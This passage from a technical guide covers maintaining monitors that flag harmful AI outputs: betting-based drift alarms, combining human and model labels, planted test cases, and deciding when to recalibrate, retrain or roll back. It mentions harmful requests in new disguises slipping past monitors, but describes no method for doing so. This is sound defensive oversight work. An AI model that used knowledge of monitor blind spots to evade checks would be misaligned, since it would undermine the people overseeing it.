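The lower bound stays valid however often the operator checks it. Unlike the alarms that use only scores, this test doesn't respond to harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Only moving the digits consistently worsened the classifier's performance enough to raise the alarm, although to a person that change arguably looks the least harmful.

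In their simulations, 1,000 reference labels left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerated increase was 5 points. Misses will never raise the overall error rate of a monitor for rare harms by 5 points. An operator can instead test the number of harmful items found in the band near the threshold, using the same betting method as the drift alarms.

Suppose misses in the band triple from 4 to 12 a day, which raises the expected finds from 0.4 to 1.2 a day. The gambler starts with one unit, and a day with k finds multiplies the money by 3^k × e^(−0.8), which is how many times more likely k finds are at the new rate than at the old one. A day with no finds multiplies the money by 0.45, a day with one find by 1.35 and a day with two by 4. At the old rate, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. At the new rate, the money typically grows by 68% a day and reaches 20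 units in about six days, by which time the monitor will have missed about 70 harmful outputs in the band.

| Audit of 1,000 outputs a day | Finds a day, before | Finds a day, after | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold, perfect reviewers | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6 days |
| Near the threshold, 0.1% false labels | 1.4 | 2.2 | 15 days |
| Uniform, perfect reviewers | 0.005 | 0.013 | 22 months |

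These delays assume that the betting starts on the day of the change. If it started months earlier, the gambler would already have lost most of the money. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution, which is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them succeeds. With a limit of 20 units, the guaranteed average time between false alarms is then only 20 days. An operator who wants a guarantee of at least a year needs a limit of 365 units, which lengthens the six-day delay to about 11 days.

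### Combining human and machine labels

Language models can label far more items than people can, but they make their own mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct for these:

estimate = machine's rate on many items + (human rate − machine's rate) on a few items.

For example, suppose a model labels 50,000 suspicious outputs and calls 2% of them harmful. People and the model both label another 1,000. The people call 15 harmful, and the model calls those 15 and 4 others harmful. The estimated harmful rate is 2% + (1.5% − 1.9%), or 1.6%. Its standard error is about 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take more than 2,000 additional human labels.

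As long as the few items people label are a random sample of the same traffic, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The gain also depends on finding the model's mistakes. If people check 1,000 random outputs in the running example and agree with the model on all of them, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 3,000 outputs a day. People therefore need to concentrate their labeling on high-risk outputs here too, with the usual weights.

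Zhang and colleagues' risk monitor for deployed models combines this estimate with the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They tested it on a language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, one question came with a true answer and 15 had only machine labels. From step 200, they added questions that the model could not answer, and its average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm went off at about step 500, compared with step 530 when the monitor used only the true answers.

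In that test, using 15 machine labels for every human label shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. A stronger labelling model helped more, with the average alarm coming at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for the smallest model tried. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer.

### Planted test cases

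An operator can avoid searching for rare harmful outputs by having staff send known harmful requests through the live system and count how many the monitor flags. If it misses 50 of 1,000, the miss rate on these cases is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. To get the same precision from real traffic in the running example, the operator would have to find and label ten days' worth of harmful outputs.

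Planted cases also show whether the monitor is running. If staff had sent one through each of Anthropic's channels every day, the missing flags from the contractors' channel would have been obvious. Reviewers need test cases too. Pinterest's labelling model must pass a test on expert-labelled items before the company uses it for a new policy, and staff repeat the test with fresh items to detect changes in the model, the content or the rules.

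The result applies only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of familiar harmful requests and 60% of those in a new disguise. If the new disguise makes up a fifth of real attacks, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 16%, but planted cases that include only familiar requests still indicate 5%. Training the monitor on the planted cases makes the figure even less informative.

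Old flags are a poor source of test cases for misses because the monitor has already caught them. Misses found in a random audit are a better source. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes the same problem for false alarms from AI agent monitors. An operator's known safe examples are usually ones the monitor accepted, and they differ from the safe ones it wrongly flagged. The paper's method adapts the known examples to look more like the alarms, then ranks the alarms so that people can check the most likely mistakes first. It is not designed to find misses.

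### When to audit, recalibrate, retrain or roll back

A maintenance routine starts with regular audits and planted cases. The operator's next step depends on the kind of change these checks show.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A drift alarm, more complaints, or a new chatbot, market or policy | Not yet known | Extra audit |
| More errors near the threshold, with items still in roughly the right order | Shifted scores or a new base rate | Recalibrate the threshold |
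| Harmful items that score far below the threshold | New disguise or new kind of harm | Retrain |
| A jump in errors just after an update | Faulty release | Roll back |
| Items without a score | Broken monitor | Repair it and audit what passed |

The operator can use the audit near the threshold directly to recalibrate. With 4 harmful outputs among the 10,000 in the band, lowering the threshold to flag the whole band would prevent 4 misses and add 9,996 false flags. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2,499 times as bad as a false flag, so an operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad should leave the threshold alone. If the band's misses triple to 12 a day, the break-even ratio falls to 832, and the same operator should lower the threshold.

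Lowering the threshold does not help with harmful outputs that score near zero, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most of the traffic. Retraining the monitor can help, but the 12 missed outputs that audits find each month are too few to train on alone. Staff can use them to search stored traffic for similar cases or to write new examples. They should keep some of the missed outputs out of the training set to test the retrained monitor, and then choose a new threshold for it.

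Before replacing a version or rolling one back, the operator can run both versions on the same traffic and have reviewers read only the outputs on which the versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 2,000 of a day's million outputs, which reviewers can read in two days at the earlier pace. If the new version passes six harmful outputs that the old one flagged, and flags two harmful outputs that the old one passed, it misses four more a day. Harmful outputs that both versions miss don't affect this difference, so the operator can measure it without knowing either version's miss rate. A rollback makes sense if the old version does better on current traffic, but it won't undo a change in the attackers' methods.

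The audit needs checking when its tools change. Before Pinterest replaces the scores it uses for sampling, staff estimate prevalence with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error, since better scores should only make the estimate more precise. Pinterest also records each version of its policies and labelling instructions, and relabels some older items so that figures from before and after a change are comparable.
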